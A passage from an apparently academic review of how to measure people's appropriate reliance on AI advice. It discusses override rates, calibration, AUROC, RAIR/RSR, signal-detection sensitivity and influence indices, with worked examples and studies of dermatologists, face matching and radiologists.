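The increase in overrides is also hard to interpret because the same people got both feedback and money. On the puzzle without the chat, 64.2% of them answered correctly, compared with 42.4% of people who got neither. That 22-point difference almost exactly matches the increase in overrides of wrong advice. People may have rejected more wrong answers because they put more effort into solving the puzzles, not because they had learned to distrust the chatbot.

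Across the three studies, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. Some of what Shaw and Nave count as surrender may thus be deference as they define it. But people filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so their scores could partly reflect how much they had just used the chatbot.

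To test feedback on its own, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students in their third experiment to get feedback or not. The AI was either right in all of the first four rounds or wrong in all of them. In the fifth round, it argued against the correct answer in which the student had been most confident. With feedback, students who talked with the AI gave in 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

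Feedback can therefore change how much people rely on an AI, even without extra payment for being right. The feedback here was easier to learn from than in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where the chatbot was right about half the time and its past accuracy didn't help predict whether it would be right on the next puzzle.

People who get no feedback may still have some sense of how often an AI is wrong, even if they do not act on it. In Experiment 2, the AI was wrong in all of the first four rounds for one group of students and right in all four for another. The first group said afterwards that the AI had made mistakes more often (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but in the final round it persuaded 89% of the first group and 90% of the second.

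## Why ratings alone cannot show whether a user checks the AI

Ratings might reveal so little in these experiments because people are bad at judging their own answers, but even perfectly calibrated ratings would not identify the users who check the AI. Suppose Anna, Beth and Carol are all perfectly calibrated, and each answers the same 100 questions with an AI that is right on 80 of them.

- Anna follows the AI every time and rates every answer at 80%.
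- Beth checks each of the AI's answers. She corrects 10 of its 20 errors and never rejects a right answer. She rates the answers she follows at 89%, since 80 of those 90 are right, and the ones she overrides at 100%.
- Carol follows the AI every time, but has noticed that it does better on easy questions. She rates the 50 easy ones at 94% and the 50 hard ones at 66%. The AI gets 47 of the easy ones and 33 of the hard ones right.

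| | Anna | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers submitted | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Average confidence on AI-right items | 80 | 89 | 82 |
| Average confidence on AI-wrong items | 80 | 94 | 70 |
| AI errors caught | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Anna's ratings are all tied, so her AUROC is 0.50. Beth submits 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, which make 900 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in the 100 pairs that include one of her corrections, and the other 800 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so her AUROC is (100 + 400)/900 = 0.56. Carol submits 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which make 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 799 of them (47 × 17), and 702 are ties, so her AUROC is (799 + 351)/1,600 = 0.72.

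Only Beth checks the AI's answers, but her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones less well than Carol's do. When Beth catches an error, she fixes it, so she never submits the answer she had reason to doubt. Her wrong answers are the AI errors she missed, and she has no more reason to doubt them than the correct AI answers she accepted. She is also more confident on the items the AI got wrong, because half of her answers there are her own corrections.

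The Brier score ranks Beth first, at 0.089, compared with 0.140 for Carol and 0.160 for Anna. But someone who blindly followed a better AI that was right on 90 of the questions, and rated every answer at 90%, would score 0.090.

Beth might also be unable to tell which of her answers are more likely to be right. If she rated all 100 answers at 90%, she would still be perfectly calibrated, but her confidence would be the same on AI-right and AI-wrong items. The flat confidence that Shaw and Nave found in their third study is therefore consistent with both a person who catches half of the AI's errors and one who checks nothing.

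Good calibration is no better as a sign of checking. Anna's is perfect, and all she needed was the AI's overall record.

### What randomising the AI's errors adds

Carol's ratings depend only on difficulty, so her 12-point gap would disappear if the 20 wrong answers were chosen at random. Her ratings would then average 80% both on items the AI got right and on items it got wrong, and her AUROC would fall to 0.50. She would no longer be calibrated, because her ratings would still vary with difficulty while the AI would be right 80% of the time at every difficulty level. Once she noticed this, she would rate every item at 80%, as Anna does.

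Randomisation does not help rank Anna and Beth. If Beth still catches half of the errors, both women's averages stay the same, and a researcher who treats lower confidence on AI-wrong items as a sign of checking would rank Anna higher. Treating higher confidence as the sign would not work either, because real users are not perfectly calibrated. Someone who finds the AI's tempting errors especially convincing would also be more confident on AI-wrong items, without correcting any of them.

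Asking people to rate the AI's answer instead of their own final answer would help. Beth would give 0% to the 10 answers she rejects and 89% to the rest, so her ratings would average 89% when the AI was right and 44% when it was wrong. Their AUROC would be 0.75, which is hardly distinguishable from Carol's 0.72 without randomisation. With randomisation, Carol's AUROC would fall to 0.50 and Beth's would not. Even then, the ratings would show only that Beth doubted some of the wrong answers. Ruth, in the earlier example, doubted all four of the AI's errors and submitted them anyway. A researcher has to look at a person's final answers to learn whether she acts on her doubts.

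### When a calibrated user should follow the AI

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a calibrated user scores highest by following the AI whenever it is more likely than she is to be right on that item.

Suppose Tom is 70% sure of his answer to a question with two options, and a chatbot that is right on 80% of such questions gives the other answer. If their mistakes are unrelated, then before Tom saw the chatbot's answer, the chance that he was right and the chatbot wrong was 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the chance of the reverse was 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Because they disagree, one of these two cases must be true, so the chatbot's answer has a 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 63% chance of being right, and Tom should switch. If he had been 90% sure, his own answer would have had a 69% chance of being right, and he should have kept it.

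Under this rule, Anna is right to follow the AI every time, as Nora was, if her own chance of answering correctly is below 80% on each question and she can't tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

The rule can also lead someone to override the AI without checking it. Suppose Carol would get 75% of the hard questions right by herself, while the AI gets only 66% of them right. She would do better to give her own answers to those questions. A researcher would then see her override the AI many times, often correctly, even though she had checked none of its outputs.

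People can apply the rule well only if they judge both their own chance of being right and the AI's chance well. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, studied how well people judge their own. Overconfident people may dismiss good advice, and underconfident people may accept bad advice. In their first study, participants predicted people's incomes, rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction and then made a final prediction. Participants made more errors when their confidence did not match whether they were right.

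Ma and colleagues then tried three ways of improving people's confidence judgements, without any AI. People's confidence was closer to their accuracy than in a control group when they were asked to think the opposite or given feedback on their calibration, though they found thinking the opposite more demanding. Asking people to treat decisions as bets did not clearly help. In a final study with an AI, calibrating people's self-confidence improved their performance and reduced underreliance but not overreliance.

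That result fits the rule. A person who learns that she is less accurate than she thought should follow the AI more often. She will accept more of its right answers, but she has gained no new way to spot the wrong ones.

### Good reasons for following wrong advice

If every accepted wrong answer counts as overreliance, Anna overrelies 20 times. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the term can also mean delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. By that definition, whether Anna ever overrelies depends on what she could have done instead.

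*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) names the two standards. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether the person or the AI could be expected to do better. Anna's reliance is appropriate by the second standard. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes a similar point, that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for how little the person knew when she decided.

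Philosophers have asked a related question about how to treat the judgements of experts, which most people cannot check. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) warns that blind deference can let hidden errors through and that irrational scepticism can make people reject judgements better than their own. It proposes that people treat the AI's view as part of their total evidence. The rival view, preemptionism, holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons rather than add to them. Even on the total-evidence view, a user with no relevant knowledge may still accept nearly everything a reliable AI tells her.

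Shaw and Nave's participants still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers when they got feedback. This does not settle whether they were following it for good reasons, because feedback on a few puzzles should not change a well-founded opinion of the chatbot very much.

Suppose a user's past experience amounts to 20 answers from a chatbot, 18 of them right, so she expects it to be right 90% of the time. She then sees three right answers and three wrong ones. A simple way to update is to add the new answers to the old:

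(18 + 3)/(20 + 6) = 21/26 = 81%.

(In Bayesian terms, her belief starts as a Beta(18, 2) distribution and ends as Beta(21, 5).) In the group with incentives and feedback, people got 64% of the puzzles right without the chat. A user with that chance of solving the next puzzle alone should still follow a chatbot she gives an 81% chance of being right, even though it has just been wrong half the time.

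How far she should lower her estimate depends on how much past experience she counts:

| Answers' worth of past experience, 90% right | Estimate after three right and three wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 81% |
| 100 | 88% |

The estimate falls below 64% only with the weakest of these starting points. Someone who used the chat on about half of the puzzles would also have had about three chances to learn from it, not six. So a person who keeps following the AI after so little feedback isn't necessarily deferring heuristically.

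The example assumes that she treats the puzzles like everything else she has asked. If she recognises them as trick questions, which she has rarely seen a chatbot answer, she should give her general experience less weight and may belong near the top of the table. Shaw and Nave could have narrowed the possibilities by asking people beforehand how many of the puzzles they expected the chatbot to get right.

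Feedback is a better test when it should move the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy past her own chance of being right. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI was right or wrong four times in a row. The same user would have ended with an estimate of 92% after four right answers or 75% after four wrong ones. If she were 85% sure of her own answer, she should follow the AI only after the right answers. Such a user would show the large effect of feedback found in that experiment, but so would someone using a cruder rule, such as abandoning an AI that keeps failing.

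Researchers can also try to rule out good reasons for following the advice by making it nearly always wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* does this because following good advice may be an efficient division of labour. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which the AI almost always got wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 among people with no money at stake and lowered their share of right answers from 28% to 10%.

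This design shows that people did not benefit from following the AI, but it is weaker evidence that they were unreasonable to expect a benefit. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. A participant who was familiar with such models therefore had some reason to trust the answers she saw.

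### Checking when it is cheap

Even a user who has good reason to trust the AI should check its answer if checking takes little time or effort. So far she has had only two choices, to follow the AI or to keep her own answer, and she can check to find out which to choose.

Let *q* be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds and corrects an error, and *f* the chance that it makes her reject a right answer. If a right answer is worth *V*, a check is worthwhile when it costs less than

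*V* × [*q* × *d* − (1 − *q*) × *f*].

The AI is wrong 20% of the time, and Beth catches half of its errors without rejecting any right answers, so each check gains her an average of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 right answers. If Carol could check as well as Beth, each check would gain her an average of 0.03 right answers on easy questions and 0.17 on hard ones. If a check must gain at least 0.05 right answers to justify the effort, she should check only the hard questions. She would expect to catch 8.5 errors with 50 checks, compared with Beth's 10 errors with 100.

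The effort needed to check an AI's answer depends heavily on the task. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI used to determine whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI highlights a path, she can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall, and she has to solve the maze herself only if it does. Many tasks have no comparably easy check. For example, if an AI predicts that a defendant will be re-arrested, a list of the factors behind the prediction does not let anyone confirm that it is right.

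Fok and Weld used this difference to explain why AI explanations so often fail to help. They checked 29 comparisons from earlier research for cases where people working with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in all five comparisons where they judged that the explanations let people verify the answer. It happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation had the same effect. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

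*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) provides more direct evidence by varying how hard the explanation was to use. On both medium and hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was a highlighted path than when it was a written description. At least some people who accept wrong answers would therefore check them if checking took less effort.

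*PA-User* (2026) builds the same trade-off into a simulated user, who accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, the stakes and how much effort the user has left. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stakes are 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for casual explanations. When the stakes are set to zero for every subject, the simulated user always accepts. This shows that uncritical acceptance in a low-stakes experiment need not carry over to a medical question, although the simulation isn't evidence of how people behave.

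Some of Shaw and Nave's puzzles may have been quick to check. A person who notices that each machine in the earlier example makes one part in five minutes can reject the answer "100 minutes" in seconds, but someone who doesn't notice this may have to solve the puzzle from scratch.

Participants also had little money at stake. For the user who thinks the chatbot is right 81% of the time, a check that catches half of its errors is worth 0.19 × 0.5 × 20 cents, or about 2 cents, leaving aside the lottery. If she values her time at $12 an hour, the check must take less than six seconds to be worth making for the money alone. Many participants probably wanted to be right for its own sake too, and for them a longer check would have been reasonable. So a researcher who wants to call a participant careless needs some idea of how much time and effort a check would have taken.

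People can also use an explanation to tell good answers from bad ones without verifying anything. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must allow verification to be useful, arguing that it ignores correlations between explanations and the AI's predictions. Suppose a chatbot cites a source for most of its right answers and few of its wrong ones. A user could reject every answer that lacks a source without opening any of the sources. She would catch real errors, even among equally difficult questions, because right answers are more likely to have citations. Researchers who randomised whether the AI is right would detect her failure to check only if they also made citations equally common in right and wrong answers.

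### Following too often or on the wrong items

A person can lose points by following the AI at the wrong rate, or by following it at the right rate but on the wrong items. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two losses. They begin with a contradiction in the usual analysis. People with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more. But when researchers sort the errors by outcome, most come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should follow it less.

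In the framework, a decision-maker chooses between the person's unaided answer and the AI's. Her reliance level is the share of disagreements on which she goes with the AI. Guo and colleagues compare her actual score, *B*, with three other scores:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping the unaided answer.
- *R*, the benchmark, is what a rational decision-maker would score by choosing item by item with the available information.
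- *R*ₘ is the best this rational decision-maker could do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

The two losses are then

- reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀)
- discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀).

Dividing each loss by *R* − *R*₀ expresses it as a share of what the person and the AI could gain by combining their answers well.

Suppose Tom and a chatbot answer 100 two-option questions. They agree on 60, and 48 of those shared answers are right. They disagree on 20 history questions, where the chatbot gets 18 right and Tom gets 2, and on 20 questions about Tom's home town, where the chatbot gets 6 right and Tom gets 14. Overall the chatbot scores 72 and Tom 64, so the baseline is 72. If Tom followed the chatbot on history and trusted himself on his home town, he would score 48 + 18 + 14 = 80. This is the benchmark if he can use only the subject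 of a question to decide whose answer to trust.

| On the 40 disagreements, Tom follows | *B* | *R*ₘ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 40 | 72 | 72 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 of each subject | 68 | 80 | 0 | 1.5 |
| the 20 on history | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row assumes that he picks the 10 at random within each subject. In that row Tom follows the chatbot on the right number of questions and still scores below the chatbot alone. Telling him to trust it more or less would not fix this, because his mistake is ignoring the subject. In the last row he does as well as he can, yet he accepts two wrong history answers and rejects six right ones about his home town. An outcome-based count of inappropriate reliance would include all eight cases.

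Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong items. If that is right, warning people to trust the AI less would not have helped much.

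In a study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than people were that the rational benchmark was only slightly above the score from always following the AI. Human judgement could add little, so we could learn almost nothing about people's habits of checking the AI from a low override rate in this task.

In the third study, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction from the start. The reanalysis found that people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought how often people followed the AI closer to the ideal without helping them tell when to follow it.

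These estimates depend on how well the researchers can work out what a rational decision-maker would have known. When every item is different, as with written reviews, there are no repeated cases from which to estimate the AI's chance of being right. Guo and colleagues' main analysis treats the observed outcomes as if they were the true probabilities. The rational decision-maker then knows the right answer to any item that occurs only once, so some of the discrimination loss may reflect errors that no real person could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues also ran a more cautious analysis that grouped similar items, and report that it supported their conclusions.

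The benchmark also ignores effort. It assumes that the decision-maker takes in all the available information perfectly, so a person who sensibly skips a laborious check still appears to lose points. A low discrimination loss also doesn't show that someone examined the AI's answers. Tom avoids this loss completely by looking at the subject of each question. Guo and colleagues note that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or one's own, and their two measures do not separate these causes.

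The framework does not cover a person who rejects the AI's answer and gives a third one, as people can on an open-ended puzzle. It also requires knowing what she would have answered without the AI, because otherwise a researcher cannot tell on which items the two disagreed. Shaw and Nave did not collect such answers, so neither loss can be calculated for the people who used their chatbot.

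## First answers, switches and overrides

In a two-step design, each person answers a question alone, then sees the AI's output and may revise the answer. The first answer shows roughly what the person would have submitted without help. Suppose the chatbot tells the student with the machine puzzle that the answer is 100 minutes. It caused her mistake if she first wrote "5 minutes" and then changed it to 100, but not if she had already written 100. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies, 20 of which used this design.

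### Agreement and influence

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed to the AI's answer. If a person's first answer matched the AI's, keeping it does not show that they relied on the AI.

The two measures can differ widely. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, final answers matched the AI's 73% of the time, but people who answered first switched on only 35% of disagreements. These figures suggest that about 60% of their first answers already matched the AI's. Someone whose first answers nearly always match the AI's can have a high agreement fraction without ever switching.

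### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The switch fraction counts good and bad switches alike. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2022 that separates them, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates the definitions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the items on which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those on which she was right at first and the AI was wrong:

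- RAIR = items she changed to the right answer / all items on which she was wrong at first and the AI was right
- RSR = items on which she kept the right answer / all items on which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

In the earlier example, Tom and a chatbot disagree on 40 of 100 two-option questions, half about history and half about his home town. The chatbot is right on 24 of the 40 and Tom on 16.

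| On the 40 disagreements, Tom follows | RAIR | RSR | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0/24 = 0% | 16/16 = 100% | 64 |
| all 40 | 24/24 = 100% | 0/16 = 0% | 72 |
| 10 of each subject, at random | 12/24 = 50% | 8/16 = 50% | 68 |
| the 20 on history | 18/24 = 75% | 14/16 = 88% | 80 |

Either measure is easy to maximise alone. Tom gets a perfect RSR by ignoring the chatbot and a perfect RAIR by always following it. Both are well above 50% only in the last row, because that is the only row where he follows the chatbot more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

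### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used the pair to study 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist judged 24 images of skin lesions by moving a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw an AI's judgement on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. The researchers randomly chose five images for the AI to get wrong and told the dermatologists that it was 80% accurate. The dermatologists got no feedback until the end.

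| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |

RAIR was 139/1,384, or 10.04%, and RSR was 487/569, or 85.6%. Together they show that the dermatologists mostly ignored the AI. Their accuracy rose only from about 64% to 65%, but that alone could also mean that they followed the AI often and made almost as many new errors as corrections. In the 1,953 cases where only the dermatologist or only the AI was right, choosing between their answers by coin toss would have raised accuracy to about 72%.

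The dermatologists' RSR was high, at 85.6%, because they seldom changed any answer. They gave up 14.4% of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected only 10.0% of their wrong answers after right advice, so the high RSR doesn't show that they were good at spotting the AI's errors.

The scoring probably made the advice look less useful than it was. Küper and colleagues counted a slider position as right only if it was clearly on the correct side, so anything from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. If the AI correctly classified a lesion as malignant, a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 got no credit. If the AI wrongly classified a malignant lesion as benign, a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 55 went from a right answer to a wrong one.

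Küper and colleagues also measured how far people moved, using the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second rating − first rating)/(AI's rating − first rating).

It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it fully. It averaged about 0.1 for both right and wrong advice, and was reliably but only very slightly higher for right advice.

Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

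### When explanations change how often people follow

Explanations can also raise RAIR and lower RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the AI's prediction, and RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

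If an AI is usually right, people can raise a single score for appropriate reliance just by following the AI more, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

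Some explanations seem to help people with both correct and incorrect advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten law-school admission questions each, with an AI that was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it on 63% of the questions it got right and corrected it on 28% of those it got wrong. With explanations written by ChatGPT-5, the figures were 89% and 48%. The students did not answer before seeing the AI's answer, so some of this agreement may not reflect its influence. In a similar study with visual puzzles, participants given explanations from a language model corrected the AI's errors least often, 16% of the time, but the differences between types of support were not statistically significant.

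### Overriding as signal detection

Signal detection theory, which provides the measure *d*′, can separate how well a person tells right advice from wrong from how readily she overrides any advice. Overriding wrong advice counts as a hit, and overriding right advice counts as a false alarm. Her sensitivity is then

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong advice she overrides) − *z*(share of right advice she overrides).

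A value of zero means she overrides both equally often. Someone who follows everything 90% of the time would score zero, and so would someone who tosses a coin.

The override rates from Shaw and Nave's third study, in which some people got incentives and feedback, give these results:

| | Overrode wrong advice | Overrode right advice | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither incentives nor feedback | 20.0% (*z* = −0.84) | 12.4% (*z* = −1.16) | about 0.3 |
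| Incentives and feedback | 42.3% (*z* = −0.19) | 7.8% (*z* = −1.42) | about 1.2 |

Without incentives or feedback, people could barely tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. With both, they were much better at telling them apart, although their average confidence hardly changed.

General distrust cannot explain the improvement. The second group overrode 42.3% of the wrong advice and 7.8% of the right advice. If they had only become more suspicious, and were no better than the first group at telling right advice from wrong, overriding that much of the wrong advice would have meant overriding about 31% of the right advice too.

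These values are rough because the calculation pools everyone's answers, which can distort *d*′ when some people override much more readily than others. For example, one person might override 16% of wrong advice and 2% of right advice, while another overrides 84% and 50%. Each has a *d*′ of about 1, but their pooled rates of 50% and 26% give a *d*′ of only 0.64.

The rates also cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot. People probably consult it more when they are unsure, and incentives may have changed who consulted it and on which puzzles. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that this matters. In its first experiment, 80 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. For some pairs, the AI's verdict appeared with the photographs. For others, people had to ask for it, and they did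 so 27% of the time. They agreed with the verdict more often when they had asked for it, and this difference arose mainly on pairs where the verdict was right.

Calculating *d*′ separately for each person would avoid the pooling problem, but someone who never overrides the AI has override rates of 0%, for which *z* is infinite. A common fix adds half a case to each count of overrides and one case to each total. Anna always follows an AI that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Her adjusted override rates are 0.5/21 when the AI is wrong and 0.5/81 when it is right, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.5. This apparent sensitivity comes only from the unequal totals.

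### Sensitivity when first answers are known

If a question has two options and the person disagrees with the AI at first, overriding it means keeping her own answer. The hit rate among disagreements is then her RSR, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RAIR. It follows that

*d*′ = *z*(RSR) + *z*(RAIR).

For the dermatologists this gives about −0.2, slightly worse than chance, though the scoring of the slider's middle range may account for that.

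Kokje and colleagues' last experiment gives a very different result. Its 86 participants judged 120 pairs of faces, 40 of them in a two-step procedure that showed the AI's answer only when it contradicted the participant's first answer. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. Going by the reported percentages, participants switched to the AI's answer in 200 of the 338 cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own in 161 of the 192 cases where only they were right.

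| | Dermatologists | Face matching |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 10% | 59% |
| RSR | 86% | 84% |
| *d*′ on disagreements | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The two groups kept their right answers about equally often, so RSR alone would make them look alike. But the people matching faces were far more willing to give up a wrong answer.

The 1.2 here is not comparable with the 1.2 from Shaw and Nave's study, because theirs includes people who would have given the chatbot's answer anyway. A high *d*′ also does not prove that someone examined the AI's output. When Tom follows the chatbot only on history questions, his *d*′ is 1.8, even though he looks only at each question's subject.

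### What confidence adds to a switch

A confidence rating for the first answer can help explain why a person switched or did not. Cohen and colleagues collected such ratings in a study of 27 master's students, who solved up to 16 visual puzzles each. The students chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They could revise both after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been about 76% accurate in the past.

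Separating the AI's answer from its explanation showed that the explanations made students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Average confidence hardly changed after the answer, going from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

The students and the AI initially disagreed in 206 cases. Students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1, but only 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching. Cohen and colleagues chose this analysis after collecting the data, and the sample was small, but the relationship is strong and unsurprising.

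It does not show good judgement, however, because a confident first answer can be wrong. Suppose Maya and Leo each disagree with an AI on 20 two-option questions. Each keeps the ten first answers they are sure of and switches to the AI's answer on the other ten.

| | Sure answers that were right | Unsure answers that were right | RAIR | RSR | Right after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 80% | 16 of 20 |
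| Leo | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 10 of 20 |

Maya and Leo both keep all their sure answers and switch on all their unsure ones, so confidence and switching are related in the same way for both. Switching this way helps only Maya, who is more confident when she is right. Leo would do as well deciding by coin toss. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how confident they were, whether they switched and whether their first answers were right. Cohen and colleagues' analysis held the correctness of the first answer constant, so the link they found between confidence and switching is not just a tendency to keep right answers. They also caution that resisting advice helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right.

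Even Maya may have decided whether to switch based only on her own confidence, without checking anything or considering why the AI disagreed. A stricter test compares items on which a person was equally confident at first. If they still switch more often when the AI is right, something besides their initial confidence must have guided them, perhaps the content of the AI's output. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in their students' first conversations, where the AI persuaded very confident students more often when it was right.

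Confidence ratings for the final answer are also more informative when separated by whether the person accepted or rejected the AI's advice. In Kokje and colleagues' last experiment, people whom the AI contradicted rated their confidence in their second answer from 1 to 7. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they rejected right advice or accepted wrong advice. When they accepted right advice, they were no more confident than when they made either of those errors.

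Confidence helped to show who was right among people who kept their answer, but not among people who switched. A likely reason is that someone who keeps her answer still has the evidence that led her to it, such as the shape of a nose, and this evidence is better when she is right. Someone who switches may have little to go on except the AI's word, which is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. But people accepted wrong advice only about 31 times, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference among those who switched.

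Kokje and colleagues conclude that people view advice sceptically once they have formed their own judgement. Their results fit this, but they did not ask participants how confident they were in their first answers. They therefore can't tell whether the people who rejected wrong advice were sure from the start or became sure after looking at the faces again. Only the second would suggest that those people had checked the AI's verdict.

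### Measures that combine switches and changes in confidence

Advice can also change a person's confidence without changing her answer. She may become more confident if the AI agrees with her, and less confident if its explanation seems weak. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, include these changes in confidence in a set of measures that they tried on four medical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis alone and then revised it with an AI's help.

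One of their measures, the influence index, compares agreement before and after the advice:

influence index = agreement between the final answers and the AI − agreement between the first answers and the AI.

Both terms are corrected for chance agreement. Two of the studies show what the index adds. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee lesions in 120 MRI scans. In the other, 7 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-ray images.

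| | X-rays | MRI scans |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 72% | 71% |
| Share of all advice after which people switched to the AI's answer | 19% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Odds of error alone / odds of error with the AI | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.22 | −0.59 |

Final agreement was almost identical, but the AI changed many of the orthopaedists' answers and very few of the radiologists'. The radiologists also had the lowest automation bias score of any group. Like the dermatologists, they avoided being misled mainly because they seldom changed their minds.

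Changes in confidence enter through the fifth row. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the share of all items on which one of these things happened:

- the AI was right, and the person switched from a wrong answer to a right one
- the AI was wrong, and the person ended with the right answer
- both were right, and the person became more confident
- both were wrong, and the person kept her answer but became less confident.

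The last case is the most useful for detecting error monitoring. An AI's agreement normally gives people a reason to be more confident, so someone whose confidence falls may have noticed a flaw in the answer they and the AI both gave. The switch fraction, RAIR and RSR all leave this case out.

The third case is weaker evidence. A person who becomes more confident whenever the AI agrees with her gets credit each time they are both right, even if she checks nothing. An expert who is already certain gets no credit for the same correct answer because she cannot raise her rating. This ceiling may have lowered the radiologists' score in the MRI study, where ratings ran from 1 to 6.

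Appropriate influence, the last row, adjusts for the appropriate reliance that would occur by chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance)/(1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance).

A negative value means that people did worse than chance. The expected figure assumes that the person's answers are unrelated to the AI's and that her confidence is equally likely to rise or fall. It ignores the possibility that confidence stays the same, which seems likely to lower scores because people often repeat a rating when their answer hasn't changed. The orthopaedists scored −0.22 even though the AI's help halved their odds of error, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that the AI did harm. The separate counts of switches and of rises and falls in confidence are easier to interpret.

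### Whether answering first changes how people use advice

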